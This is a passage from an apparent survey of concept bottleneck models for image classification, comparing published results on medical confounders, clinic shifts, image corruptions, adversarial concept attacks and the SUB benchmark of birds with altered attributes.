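PCBM-h and LaBo probably fail for different reasons. PCBM-h uses the same concepts as KnoBo, but its averages on the confounded tasks are within 0.3 points of the probe's, so its bypass evidently lets the confounder through. LaBo has no bypass, but it selects its concepts using the confounded training images, and Yang and colleagues think this biases the selection. On the skin task with two hospitals, LaBo scored 8.6% after the reversal, well below the probe's 27.1%, though it beat KnoBo by 3 points on the skin-colour task. A similar problem could affect *AnyBottle* (2026), which trains a concept bottleneck to imitate an existing dense model. If the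 dense model relies on a shortcut, a faithful bottleneck may reproduce the shortcut instead of exposing it.

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of KnoBo one at a time. On X-rays, dropping the sign penalty lowered accuracy on reversed images from 58.8% to 48.1%, still 17 points above the probe, and raised accuracy on images with the training pairing from 89.7% to 91.6%. Replacing the trained concept classifiers with CLIP similarity scores lowered accuracy to 51.5% on reversed X-rays and from 73.1% to 70.1% on ordinary ones. On skin lesions, neither change moved reversed accuracy by much more than a point. That is too little to interpret, especially as the gaps listed in that part of the results don't match the accuracies beside them. On ordinary skin images, replacing the trained classifiers lowered accuracy by 8 points.

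The medical documents contributed surprisingly little. When GPT-4 wrote the concepts from memory, the mean of the two confounded scores was 72.9% on X-rays, compared with 74.3% for concepts from PubMed. On skin images it was 78.4%, compared with 78.3%. Concepts from textbooks did slightly worse than concepts written without documents on both. Despite the paper's title, the gains seem to come from learning the concepts on separate data, constraining the head and making every prediction pass through the bottleneck. The documents do let a doctor look up where a concept came from.

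Having fewer inputs doesn't explain KnoBo's better results either. KnoBo uses 150 concept scores, far fewer than the features a large vision network usually supplies, and discarding information might have been enough to improve its performance. To test this, Yang and colleagues gave the linear probe random subsets of 15 to 135 features and gave KnoBo the same number of random concepts. KnoBo did better at every size.

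LSL is the most informative baseline because it separates the effect of the knowledge from that of the bottleneck. On X-rays it recovers most of KnoBo's advantage, scoring 55.1% on reversed images against KnoBo's 58.8%, and KnoBo does worse than LSL when its sign penalty is removed. Taken at face value, these results mean that the concept labels matter more than the bottleneck.

In eight of the ten tasks, the confounder is a property of the patient or of how the image was taken, and LSL averages 63.9% on reversed images, compared with 65.5% for KnoBo. In the other two, the confounder is the archive or the hospital, and LSL averages 29.9%, compared with 64.9% for KnoBo. Almost all the benefit of the bottleneck over the knowledge alone therefore comes from these two tasks. A likely reason is that a scanner or a clinic leaves faint marks all over an image, which remain in the backbone's features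 after LSL's fine-tuning, while answers to 150 medical questions retain much less of them. However, there are only two such tasks, and LSL also lacks the sign penalty, so the pattern is worth testing again but is not yet established.

Yang and colleagues argue more broadly that the dense models fail because their architectures have no useful built-in assumptions about medical images. As evidence, they fed images through networks with random weights and fitted a linear classifier to the output. On natural photographs, the features of an untrained ViT gave 30.7% accuracy against 16.0% for raw pixels, so the architecture alone helped somewhat. On X-rays the features did worse than raw pixels (50.6% against 53.2%), and on skin lesions the two were level. This explanation may be correct, but it isn't needed to account for the failures. The backbones in the main experiment had been trained on medical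 images, and the standard network in TravelingBirds failed because it relied on backgrounds in natural photographs, where the architecture is supposed to help.

It is less certain how well KnoBo's scores match the names of its concepts. Two medical students rated 30 of the PubMed concepts for X-rays on a scale from 1 to 4. Their ratings averaged 3.70 for relevance to diagnosis but only 2.77 for how verifiable the concept was from the image. When a concept is hard to see, its classifier is more likely to rely on something else.

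### New clinics and new patients

Reversing a confounder is a stress test. In practice, moving a model to another hospital is more likely to weaken the old correlation than to reverse it, and it also changes how the images look. Several later studies tested bottlenecks on such moves, though with models other than KnoBo.

*Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) trained CBMs to prioritise the concepts that clinicians consider important, and reported better accuracy, especially on data from outside the training domain. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained CBMs with and without this clinical knowledge on two backbones and tested them on three new datasets. Adding the knowledge raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points in two of the six comparisons and lowered it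 in the other four.

The worst case involved white blood cells. A CBM on a ResNet-34 backbone classified 99.8% of cells correctly on the collection it came from, but only 37.4% on RaabinWBC, whose images come from other devices and stains. With clinical knowledge added, its accuracy on RaabinWBC fell to 16.7%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five cell types. With a VGG16 backbone, accuracy there was 75.1% without the knowledge and 77.2% with it. For these models, the choice of backbone affected accuracy far more than the clinical knowledge did.

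He and colleagues traced part of the failure to particular concepts. Cytoplasm that is mostly blue in the training images is pink in RaabinWBC, so the colour concepts no longer activate correctly. Their repair needs only a few images per class from the new setting, labelled with the diagnosis but not with concepts. It compares each concept's scores on these images with its usual scores for that class, and marks it as unstable for that class if they vary too much. If a concept is unstable for more than half the classes, the repair sets its score to zero. If it is unstable for fewer and is normally active for the class, the repair doubles its score.

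With four images per class, this raised the ResNet-34 model's accuracy on RaabinWBC from 37.4% to 55.0% and left its accuracy on the original cells unchanged. He and colleagues describe the method as comparable to fine-tuning, which is true for skin lesions, but on RaabinWBC fine-tuning on the same images reached 75.7%. However, fine-tuning cut accuracy on the original cells to 63.0%, so the method suits a clinic that needs one model to work on cells from both sources.

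In *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a change in patient population. They trained models on Fitzpatrick17k, a skin photograph dataset, and tested them on Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), which has more varied skin tones and less common diseases. An ordinary CBM's accuracy at telling benign from malignant fell from 76.4% to 62.4%, while its concept accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 90.6%.

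Gao and colleagues attribute this to leakage. If the concepts are still right but the diagnosis is wrong, the head must have relied on other information in the scores. Their model rounds each concept score to 0 or 1, so the scores can carry less hidden information, and then learns rules that join concepts with AND and OR. Its accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, to 73.5%.

The evidence for leakage is weaker than it looks. High concept accuracy is easy to achieve here, as on CUB. The F1 score, which depends on finding the concepts that are present, fell from 59.4% to 53.1% in the ordinary CBM, so the concept predictions did get worse. A CBM that rounds its scores but doesn't use the rules still lost 9.7 points of diagnostic accuracy, so rounding alone prevented only about a third of the loss. Most lesions in DDI are benign, so a model can also gain accuracy there by answering "benign" more often.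 The rule-based model's diagnostic F1 score fell by 12.5 points, which was the smallest drop of any model compared but a much less impressive result than its accuracy suggests.

Neither study includes a dense model on the same backbone, so they show that medical CBMs can lose a great deal of accuracy in a new setting, but not whether a linear probe would have lost more. In the HAM10000 to ISIC transfer by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the dense baseline stayed ahead. So tests on an ordinary change of clinic have not yet shown an advantage like the large one KnoBo has on reversed confounders. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still counts generalization among the weaknesses of CBMs, and advises developers to test for leakage and check whether concept predictions stay consistent across sites and scanners.

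*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) uses a stricter constraint than KnoBo's sign penalty. A radiologist rated the link between each of 11 concepts and each of six diagnostic labels as strong, weak or absent, and the model cannot learn a link rated absent. KnoBo cannot rule out links this way because its signs are always +1 or −1.

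The model also computes the probability of each finding given a set of diseases. For finding k, this is 1 − (1 − λ_k) × Π(1 − η_jk), where η_jk is the chance that disease j produces the finding, λ_k is the chance that it appears for some other reason, and the product runs over the diseases present. In an invented example, pneumonia produces opacities with probability 0.6, heart failure with 0.3 and anything else with 0.1. A patient with both diseases then has opacities with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 0.75. Bayes' rule then turns the predicted findings into probabilities for each combination of diseases.

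On MIMIC-CXR, this model reached an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.763 for the same model with freely learned links and 0.683 for a dense network with the same architecture as the concept predictor. Rafferty and colleagues drew their test images from the same archive as the training images, so the result shows that a radiologist's constraints can improve accuracy when there is no distribution shift. It does not show whether they would help at another hospital.

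## Corrupted images on ImageNet and CUB

Noise, blur and dead pixels make every cue harder to see but, unlike reversed confounders, don't make any cue misleading, so a model gains little by ignoring the background. Zhang and colleagues tested three CBMs on images with this kind of corruption.

The three models are a label-free CBM, a post-hoc CBM and DCBM, whose concepts are clusters of image crops. All use the same frozen CLIP network. Each model standardises its concept scores before they reach the label head, subtracting a score's average over clean (undamaged) images and dividing by its standard deviation over those images, here called its clean spread. Zhang and colleagues fitted every part on clean images and then froze it, so damage could affect the models only through the CLIP features. On ImageNet, DCBM has 2,048 concepts and the other two have 4,589. On CUB, DCBM has 1,024, the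 label-free model has 329, and the post-hoc model has the 112 human-labelled attributes that Koh and colleagues used.

Four of the ten corruptions come from ImageNet-C: Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression. The other six imitate faults in a sensor or its data link: random dead pixels, salt-and-pepper noise, small scattered occlusions, one large masked patch, missing rows and columns, and pixels missing on a regular grid. Each corruption has five severity levels. The masked patch, for example, covers 2% of the image at severity 1 and 30% at severity 5. Zhang and colleagues set these levels with image-similarity measures before running any model, but they warn that corruptions at the same severity are not equally hard.

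They ran each test image through each model twice, once clean and once corrupted, and compared the two runs at every stage.

### From features to concepts to labels

At severity 5, the cosine similarity between an image's clean and corrupted features averages 0.72 on ImageNet, where 1 means the same direction. The concept scores change much more. The highest-scoring concept changes in 82 to 91% of images, depending on the model, and on average only about one of the top five concepts stays in the top five. The rank correlation between clean and corrupted scores across all concepts is 0.41 to 0.48. Accuracy falls from 70–75% to 27–35%. On CUB, the similarity is 0.73, the top concept changes in 89 to 100% of images, and accuracy falls from 75–78% to 16–29%.

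Zhang and colleagues overstate how well the direction of the features survives corruption. They conclude that it largely survives and that the damage shows mainly in the concept scores. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the similarity at severity 5 was still 0.85, yet accuracy had fallen from about 95% to about 55%. On CUB, the harshest Gaussian noise left a similarity of 0.60, but DCBM's accuracy was 3% and its concept ranking was unrelated to the clean one (a correlation of 0.01). So a similarity of 0.6 can mean that almost nothing useful is left. The linear probe, which has no concept layer, also loses a lot of accuracy on corrupted images, as shown below. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't show how much accuracy is lost at each stage.

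The share of images whose top concept changes can also be misleading, because a list of thousands of concepts contains many near-synonyms, and a swap between two of them counts as a change. Masking 2% of each image changed DCBM's top concept in 48% of ImageNet images but lowered accuracy by only five points.

Tiny changes in concept activations can alter a prediction. For one clean photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo, DCBM's strongest concept has an activation of 0.00066. Random dead pixels at severity 3 lower it to 0.00058. This drop of 0.00008 is almost three times the concept's clean spread of 0.00003, so its standardised score falls from +4.4 to +1.6. The head multiplies this score by a fixed weight, so the concept's contribution falls to little more than a third of its clean value. Other concepts change too, and the model predicts an American egret, another white bird.

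DCBM has difficulty with corrupted images because the differences between images that it relies on are about as small as the changes that corruption causes. The division by 0.00003 doesn't cause this difficulty, since it only changes the units. Without it, the head would need weights more than 30,000 times as large to use the same differences.

A new concept ranking doesn't always produce a wrong answer. Motion blur at severity 3 reordered the concepts for the same cockatoo just as visibly, but their contributions still added up to the right class. The explanation can therefore change even when the label is correct.

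### Why norm and entropy checks miss the reordering

DCBM's concept layer ends in a softmax, which turns the scores into 2,048 positive activations that add up to 1. The scores are nearly equal, so each activation is close to 1/2,048, or about 0.0005. A simple monitor might track the length of the activation vector (its norm) or its entropy, which measures how evenly the total is spread over the concepts. At severity 5, the norm changes by less than 0.1% and the entropy by less than 0.001, so both checks would pass even though the top concept changes in 91% of images.

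The sum, norm and entropy of concept activations don't depend on which concept has which value, so they can stay the same when corruption changes the concepts' ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that corruption changes the activations of four concepts from 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 to 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28. All three measures are unchanged, but the rank correlation between the original and corrupted activations is −1 because the order has reversed.

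Zhang and colleagues suggest that monitors should therefore track ranks, but they have not tested such a monitor in the field. Their rank statistics compare a corrupted image with a clean copy of the same image, which a camera with a dirty lens cannot supply. A working monitor would need another reference, such as the usual ranking for the predicted class or a statistical test against a stored set of clean images. It would also have to tolerate harmless changes in rank, or a small masked patch would trigger it on half the images.

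The blind spot may also be narrower than the norm and entropy figures suggest, since they describe DCBM's activations before standardisation. After standardisation, the score for the cockatoo's top concept changed by 2.8 units, so a monitor placed there might detect more. The other two models have no softmax, so their scores need not add up to a fixed total.

### Which corruptions hurt most

Gaussian noise is the most harmful corruption for every model on both datasets. The label-free model's ImageNet accuracy falls from 75.5% on clean images to 62% at severity 1, 40% at severity 3 and 9% at severity 5. The table gives accuracy at severity 5 for five of the ten corruptions.

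| Corruption | DCBM, ImageNet | Label-free, ImageNet | Post-hoc, ImageNet | DCBM, CUB | Label-free, CUB | Post-hoc, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5% | 9% | 8% | 3% | 8% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 14% | 20% | 18% | 9% | 15% | 16% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 18% | 26% | 24% | 17% | 22% | 24% |
| Fog | 28% | 36% | 33% | 28% | 34% | 42% |
| One masked patch | 47% | 54% | 52% | 16% | 17% | 35% |

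On ImageNet, the masked patch is the mildest of the ten corruptions for all three models. On CUB, it is among the worst for DCBM and the label-free model, probably because a fire engine is recognisable from two thirds of a photograph, but similar bird species may differ only in the part that the patch covers. The mildest corruption on CUB is fog for DCBM and the regular grid of missing pixels for the other two models. With that grid, those two still classify 38% and 43% of the birds correctly.

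On ImageNet, the ten corruptions have the same order of difficulty for all three models, although the models get their concepts in different ways. This fits Knab and colleagues' point that sensitivity to damaged inputs comes largely from the backbone, which all three models share. The order could therefore change with another backbone, and Zhang and colleagues tested only one.

### Comparison with a linear probe

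As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the same CLIP features. Zero-shot CLIP is a second baseline. The table compares accuracy on clean images with average accuracy over the ten corruptions at severity 3.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | Share kept | CUB, clean | CUB, corrupted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | 71% | 81.4% | 59.1% | 73% |
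| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 50.7% | 74% | 55.4% | 41.0% | 74% |
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 65% | 75.8% | 35.1% | 46% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | 70% | 75.1% | 39.7% | 53% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | 69% | 77.7% | 50.8% | 65% |

The probe is more accurate than every CBM on both clean and corrupted images. On ImageNet, however, corruption does not widen the gap. The label-free model trails the probe by 4.2 points on clean images and 3.5 on corrupted ones, and the post-hoc model trails it by 7.7 and 7.0. One would expect the gaps to stay this similar if a linear CBM is little more than a linear probe.

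On CUB the bottlenecks do much worse. Under corruption, DCBM's gap to the probe grows from 5.6 points to 24.0, and the label-free model's from 6.3 to 19.4. Zero-shot CLIP is about 20 points behind both models on clean birds but overtakes them on corrupted ones. The post-hoc model does best of the three bottlenecks; its gap grows from 3.7 points to 8.3.

It isn't clear why CUB is so much harder for the bottlenecks. The evidence discarded by a narrow concept layer doesn't easily explain it, since the narrowest of the three, with 112 concepts, loses the least accuracy. That model is also the only one whose concepts come from human labels, which may have produced directions that corruption disturbs less. The label-free and post-hoc models have sparser heads, with only about 1% of weights nonzero, so each class has fewer concepts to rely on when corruption disturbs some of them. A sparse head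 on the raw CLIP features would help separate these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The probe's results are averages over all ten corruptions, so they also can't show whether a bottleneck adds more damage under noise than under occlusion, for example.

### Retraining on the stable concepts

Some concepts change more than others when an image is damaged. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a score called d_k, the average distance by which concept k's score moves:

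d_k = (1 / (|F| × |S|)) × Σ_f Σ_s mean over x of |a_k(x, f, s) − a_k(x)|

Here a_k(x) is the concept's score for the clean image x, and a_k(x, f, s) is its score for the same image with corruption f at severity s. F is the set of ten corruptions and S the set of five severities, so the sums cover 50 corrupted versions of each image. For DCBM, the scores are those before the softmax. Taking absolute values stops increases and decreases from cancelling. If a concept's score falls by 0.04 on one image and rises by 0.06 on another, the average absolute change is 0.05, although the mean score rises by only 0.01.

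On ImageNet, d_k is near 0.05 for most DCBM concepts but reaches about 0.12 for a minority. The other two models also have many fairly stable concepts and a few fragile ones. A low d_k doesn't make a concept useful, though. A concept with the same score for every image would have a d_k of zero but would not help the head distinguish classes. Selecting concepts by d_k is therefore useful only if a model that keeps just the stable ones classifies corrupted images better.

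Zhang and colleagues therefore removed the concepts with the highest d_k and retrained the label head on clean images. They estimated d_k on training images and used accuracy on corrupted training images to choose how many concepts to keep. On CUB, the post-hoc model's scores have no common scale, so they divided each concept's d_k by the spread of its scores on clean images. As a control, they retrained heads on random concept subsets of the same size. The table shows the change in accuracy on images corrupted at severity 3, in percentage points relative to the original model.

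| Model | ImageNet concepts kept | Stable subset | Random subset | CUB concepts kept | Stable subset | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 1,200 of 2,048 | +1.3 | −1.3 | 256 of 1,024 | +9.5 | −1.7 |
| Label-free CBM | 3,600 of 4,589 | +1.1 | −0.4 | 206 of 329 | +3.2 | −1.2 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 3,600 of 4,589 | +0.7 | −0.4 | 84 of 112 | +1.8 | −2.1 |

The gain comes from the choice of concepts, since random subsets of the same size always did worse than the original model. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.5 points, except for the post-hoc model on CUB, which lost 1.6 points on clean images and gained 1.8 on corrupted ones. Retraining the head is essential, because its weights were learned for the full set of concepts. When Zhang and colleagues neutralised the fragile concepts without changing the head, accuracy collapsed. Deleting the background weights in Waterbirds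 caused a similar problem.

None of the pruned models matches the linear probe. DCBM improves from 35.1% to 44.6% on CUB, still more than 14 points below the probe, and the gains on ImageNet are small.

The method also needs corrupted images to rank the concepts. To test whether it works on corruptions not used in the ranking, Zhang and colleagues left out each corruption in turn, ranked the concepts with the other nine and tested on the missing one. The pruned models still beat the originals in all six cases, but some gains shrank. The label-free model's gain on CUB fell from about 3 points to about 2, and the post-hoc model's on ImageNet from 0.7 to 0.4. All ten corruptions are synthetic, so corruption from a real sensor could differ from them more than they differ from one another.

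For DCBM, d_k also helps explain why some concepts are fragile. The most stable concepts come from large, sharp crops of whole objects, and the most fragile from thin, low-resolution slivers. To check that resolution was a cause, Zhang and colleagues shrank the crops behind some stable concepts to 16 pixels on the short side and recomputed the concepts. The typical d_k of these concepts rose from 0.044 to 0.106. In a set of 200 concepts, choosing by d_k beat choosing at random by 4.7 points on corrupted ImageNet images. Keeping the largest crops beat random choice by 2.5 points, so a developer could get about half the benefit without producing any corrupted images.

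### Concepts tied to image regions

The three models above score each concept once for the whole image. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEG-MIL-CBM, which scores image regions separately. The model first uses CLIP to choose likely concepts for the image. A second pretrained network draws boxes around them, and a third cuts out their outlines. Each region gets its own concept scores, which a linear layer turns into class scores. The model then adds up the class scores across regions, using learned attention weights. In an invented example, the head of a gull scores 4.0 for "gull" with a weight of 0.7, and the water scores 1.0 with a weight of 0.3. The head therefore contributes 2.8 to the total and the water 0.3, which shows that the prediction rests mainly on the head.

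Eisenberg and colleagues tested SEG-MIL-CBM on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions to CIFAR-10. The average of the published errors is 0.36 for SEG-MIL-CBM, 0.39 for a label-free CBM and 0.54 for a post-hoc CBM. SEG-MIL-CBM has its biggest lead on Gaussian noise, with an error of 0.46, compared with 0.63 for the label-free model and 0.80 for the post-hoc model. It beat the post-hoc model on all 15 corruptions and the label-free model on 11. It did worse than the label-free model on snow, brightness and pixelation, and tied with it on fog. Eisenberg and colleagues present these results as supplementary evidence because they vary so much by corruption.

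SEG-MIL-CBM was compared with a dense model, an ordinary ResNet-50, on only five corruptions, and it degraded less at severities 3 to 5. But the ResNet lacks the three pretrained networks that prepare SEG-MIL-CBM's regions, so the difference may have little to do with concepts.

The case for using regions is clearer when a misleading cue occupies a separate part of the image. Eisenberg and colleagues built a dataset of computer-generated dogs in which 90% of the training images of companion dogs have snow in the background and 90% of the training images of working dogs have jungle. On the worst combination of dog and background, a standard network scored 75.6%, the label-free CBM 46.7%, the post-hoc CBM 19.3% and SEG-MIL-CBM, which uses regions, 87.4%. The two ordinary CBMs did worse than the standard network, the opposite of the result on TravelingBirds, perhaps because concepts for the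 whole image can represent the snow as easily as the dog.

On Waterbirds, SEG-MIL-CBM's worst-group accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 60.0% for a standard network. Dividing the image into regions accounts for only a small part of that difference. In a separate set of runs, a version that treated the whole image as one region scored 68.7%, compared with 71.3% for the full model. A dense method that retrains the last layer using group labels reached 92.9%.

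### Concepts arranged in a hierarchy

Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, changed the geometry of the concept scores. In hyperbolic space, the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which suits hierarchies that branch at every level. Each concept has a cone. General concepts such as "animal" lie near the centre and have wide cones, while specific ones such as "dog" lie farther out and have narrow ones. An image activates a concept if it falls inside a scaled version of the cone:

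a = max(0, η − φ / ω)

The angle φ measures how far the image lies from the cone's axis, ω is half the cone's width, and η sets how strict the test is. With η = 1.2 and ω = 30°, for example, an image at 15° scores 0.7, and an image at 40° scores 0 because 40/30 is more than 1.2. Small changes to an image far outside the cone leave the score at exactly 0, which may help keep the list of active concepts stable.

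On CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, this model was more accurate than a label-free CBM on 13 of 15 corruptions. Its explanations also changed less. Uyterlinde and colleagues measured the overlap between explanations by dividing the number of concepts active in both the clean and the corrupted image by the number active in either. The overlap stayed above 0.7 on average even at severity 5, while for the label-free model it fell to about 0.3 on noise at severity 1.

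Part of this advantage may come from the set-up. The hyperbolic model's best accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images was 72.2%, compared with 67.9% for a label-free model whose backbone had seen the same number of training images, so it could be more accurate on corrupted images even if its accuracy fell just as much. The label-free model also has no natural zero to separate active from inactive concepts. Uyterlinde and colleagues used a cut-off that matched the average number of active concepts, and a slight change can push any score near the cut-off across it. High overlap isn't necessarily good either, because a model that listed the same concepts for every image would have a perfect overlap of 1. Uyterlinde and colleagues reduced this problem by removing the most general concepts, but the overlap between unrelated images would be a useful comparison.

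The results also may not carry over to birds. Uyterlinde and colleagues say that their approach suits CUB poorly because bird species differ in local details rather than broad categories. On clean CUB images it reached 45.3%, compared with 58.7% for a linear probe on the same features.

### Deliberate changes to the concepts

Random damage usually harms the label and the concepts together, but an attacker can change the concepts alone. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-Based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2023) searched for image changes too small to see that would remove concepts from a CBM's explanation without changing its label. With a jointly trained model, they removed 66% of the targeted concepts on CUB and 62% on knee X-rays. Sequential training lowered these figures to 56% and 54%. Combining joint and sequential training, and also training on such attacks,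 lowered them to 23% and 1%. A doctor who checked only the arthritis grade would not notice that bone spurs had been removed from the explanation.

Other work had found CBMs harder to attack than ordinary networks. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that the findings conflict because researchers changed and measured different things. They used an image generator with 15 named bird concepts, which let them alter either the generator's internal code for a picture or the concepts. They then compared a post-hoc CBM with a standard classifier on the same ResNet-50 backbone. The CBM resisted attacks on the internal code better than the standard classifier did, but it resisted attacks on the concepts less well. Under random changes of either kind, the CBM changed its prediction more often at every strength tested on birds, though the difference was statistically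 significant only when five concepts were flipped. All the test images came from the generator, so real photographs might give different results.

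## Birds with one attribute changed

Even a sharp picture can show a new combination of known attributes, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A concept layer that has learned what a yellow crown looks like should predict one here, while a layer that has only learned which concepts go with blue jays will predict a blue crown.

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to tell these two kinds of concept layer apart. It contains 38,400 generated pictures of 33 CUB species. In each picture, one attribute is replaced by another of the same kind, such as a different crown colour or breast pattern, and the rest of the bird is meant to look like the original species. There are 32 replacement attributes and 768 species-attribute pairings, with 50 pictures of each pairing.

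### Generating and checking the pictures

The pictures come from FLUX, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until the image fits a text prompt. When the prompt is for a blue jay with a yellow crown, FLUX tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two images together from the same noise, one of the yellow-crowned jay and one of just "a bird" with a yellow crown, which FLUX draws easily. At each step they compare the noise predictions for the two images point by point, averaging them where they are similar and keeping them separate where they differ. The images share all their predictions at first and none by the end, so the jay can take on the other bird's yellow crown early and develop its own details later.

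Many attempts still fail, so most of the work went into filtering. Bader and colleagues chose the 33 species that a CUB classifier recognised in all of 20 ordinary FLUX pictures, and 45 attributes that a question-answering model could identify reliably in photographs. They generated 500 pictures for each pairing of species and attribute and kept the 50 in which the question-answering model was most confident of the new attribute. They dropped pairings with fewer than 50 passing pictures, which reduced the number of pairings from 1,485 to 831. They then had four volunteers examine 40 pictures per attribute, and used the judgments to remove unreliable attributes and pairings. In a second study, volunteers picked the attribute from all the options in its group, such as every crown colour, and chose the intended one for 94.0% of the pictures.

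### New attributes and old ones

The test of CBMs uses the 17 attributes that are also among the 112 concepts researchers usually train them on. It scores how often the model reports the new attribute and how often it correctly leaves out the old one. The table shows some of the results, with the mean of the two scores added.

| Model | Concept accuracy, ordinary CUB | Reports new attribute | Leaves out old attribute | Mean of the two |
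|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 96.7% | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46% |
| Joint CBM | 96.9% | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44% |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 81.3% | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66% |
| Separate network for each concept | 79.4% | 0.4% | 100.0% | 50% |
| Independent CBM, per-image labels | 85.3% | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53% |
| Joint CBM, per-image labels | 86.0% | 27.1% | 67.1% | 47% |
| People | 82.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95% |

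The joint CBM is nearly perfect on ordinary CUB concepts but detects the new attribute in only about a third of the pictures. Even the best model, the CEM, detects it in only 45.7%, which Bader and colleagues stress is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. However, a coin toss is a poor baseline because most attributes are absent from most birds, which makes "absent" the better guess for an uncertain model.

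The model with a separate network for each concept never predicts the old attribute, but only because it predicts "absent" for nearly everything, so the two scores should be read together. Their mean corrects for this. A model that predicts "present" 30% of the time regardless of the picture would score 30% and 70%, and any other rate would also give a mean of 50%. All the models Bader and colleagues trained except the CEM have means between 44% and 53%. The independent and joint CBMs trained on class-level labels fall below 50% because they predict the old attribute more often than the new one.

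In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six CBM designs, each with a ResNet-50 backbone and three training runs. The models reported the new attribute in 28 to 34% of pictures and left out the old one in 50 to 61%, so the average of the two rates was below 50% for all six. The CEM's rates were 33% for the new attribute and 52% for the old one, which suggests that its lead in the original test came from how the original model was trained. The CEM's concept accuracy on ordinary CUB was 96% in the rerun, compared with 81% in the original.

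### Does the model recite the species?

Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the class. In one example, a CBM gave the yellow-crowned jay the exact concept list that every blue jay has in training. This would explain why the same models do so well on ordinary CUB, where all birds of a species share one list. Sharing concepts among species was supposed to discourage shortcuts, but it evidently did not prevent this one.

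The concept scores seem to depend heavily on the bird's overall appearance, but the explanation is too strong if taken literally. A model that always output the original species' list would report the old attribute in every picture and the new one in none, and score zero on both measures. The joint CBM scored 34% and 54%. Some changes may make a bird resemble another species, whose list the model then outputs, or the concept layer may respond partly to the changed part itself.

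Occlusion tests on CUB support this weaker conclusion. Saralajew and colleagues covered the body part that a concept describes and found that a CEM's concept scores barely changed. They also built a model that computes each concept score from a small patch of the image. When they trained it on class-level labels, it predicted concepts about the body, wings and tail from the head.

The SUB results could also be due to artefacts in the generated pictures that disrupt a network's predictions but not a person's. However, a CUB classifier performed well on FLUX's ordinary birds, and the filtering favoured pictures in which another model could easily detect the new attribute. Testing the same CBMs on generated birds with their usual attributes would be a better control, but the published comparison does not include it. Another possible explanation is that the pictures showed the intended species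 less reliably than the intended attributes. For six of the 33 species, the volunteers recognised the intended bird in no more than about half of the pictures.

Noisy CUB labels are another possible explanation. For the 17 attributes, annotators' marks on individual CUB photographs agree with the class-level labels only 57.5% of the time, whereas the volunteers judged 98.9% of SUB's labels correct. But this noise is compatible with the recitation account, because a model can fit labels for hidden parts only by using the rest of the bird.

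Training on the annotators' labels for each photograph, instead of class-level labels, did not solve the problem. The independent CBM trained this way reported the old attribute much less often (26% of pictures instead of 48%), but it also reported the new one less often (33% instead of 41%). The joint CBM changed in the same direction. Much of the change therefore comes from the models answering "absent" more often, and the mean rose by only 7 points for the independent CBM and 3 for the joint CBM. Class-level labels probably encourage recitation, but removing them did not teach these models to recognise the new attributes. Per-image labels are also noisy and still largely follow the species, so the experiment can't show how a CBM would do with accurate labels for every photograph.

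### CLIP-type models

Bader and colleagues also tested six models of the CLIP type, which did not learn from CUB's concept labels. These models choose one attribute from each group or "none", so guessing finds the new attribute 9.3% of the time. The models found it in 39 to 47% of pictures, while people reached 92.4% on the same task. These scores are not comparable with those of the CBMs, because choosing one crown colour rules out the others.

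The CLIP-type models chose the new attribute more often than the old one, so they respond to the changed part. But they chose the old attribute in 18 to 27% of pictures, two to three times the chance rate. Their training captions come from the web, where nearly every blue jay has a blue crown, and this may be enough to cause the error. Label-free and post-hoc CBMs that take their concept scores from CLIP could make the same error.

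### Explanations that fit the wrong bird

When a model reports the concepts typical of its predicted class instead of those in the image, the error is hard to notice because the concepts agree with the predicted label. A birdwatcher who reads "blue crown, blue wing, therefore blue jay" has to compare the explanation with the picture to find the mistake. Such explanations are least reliable for unusual birds, which people have the most reason to check.

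One possible remedy is to train concept detectors to use the right part of the image. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, used annotated image regions to train a CBM to respond more strongly to the removal of the relevant region than to the removal of another. On six datasets, it scored 8.6 to 42.2 points higher on a measure of concept trustworthiness than the best of twelve other CBMs. Such training may need few annotations. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) ties each bird attribute to one body part, and part locations for under 1% of the training photographs gave about three quarters of the pointing accuracy achieved with full annotation. A model can still get a crown's colour wrong while using the correct part of the image, so good localisation does not guarantee a good result on SUB.

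### Concept detectors trained on other images

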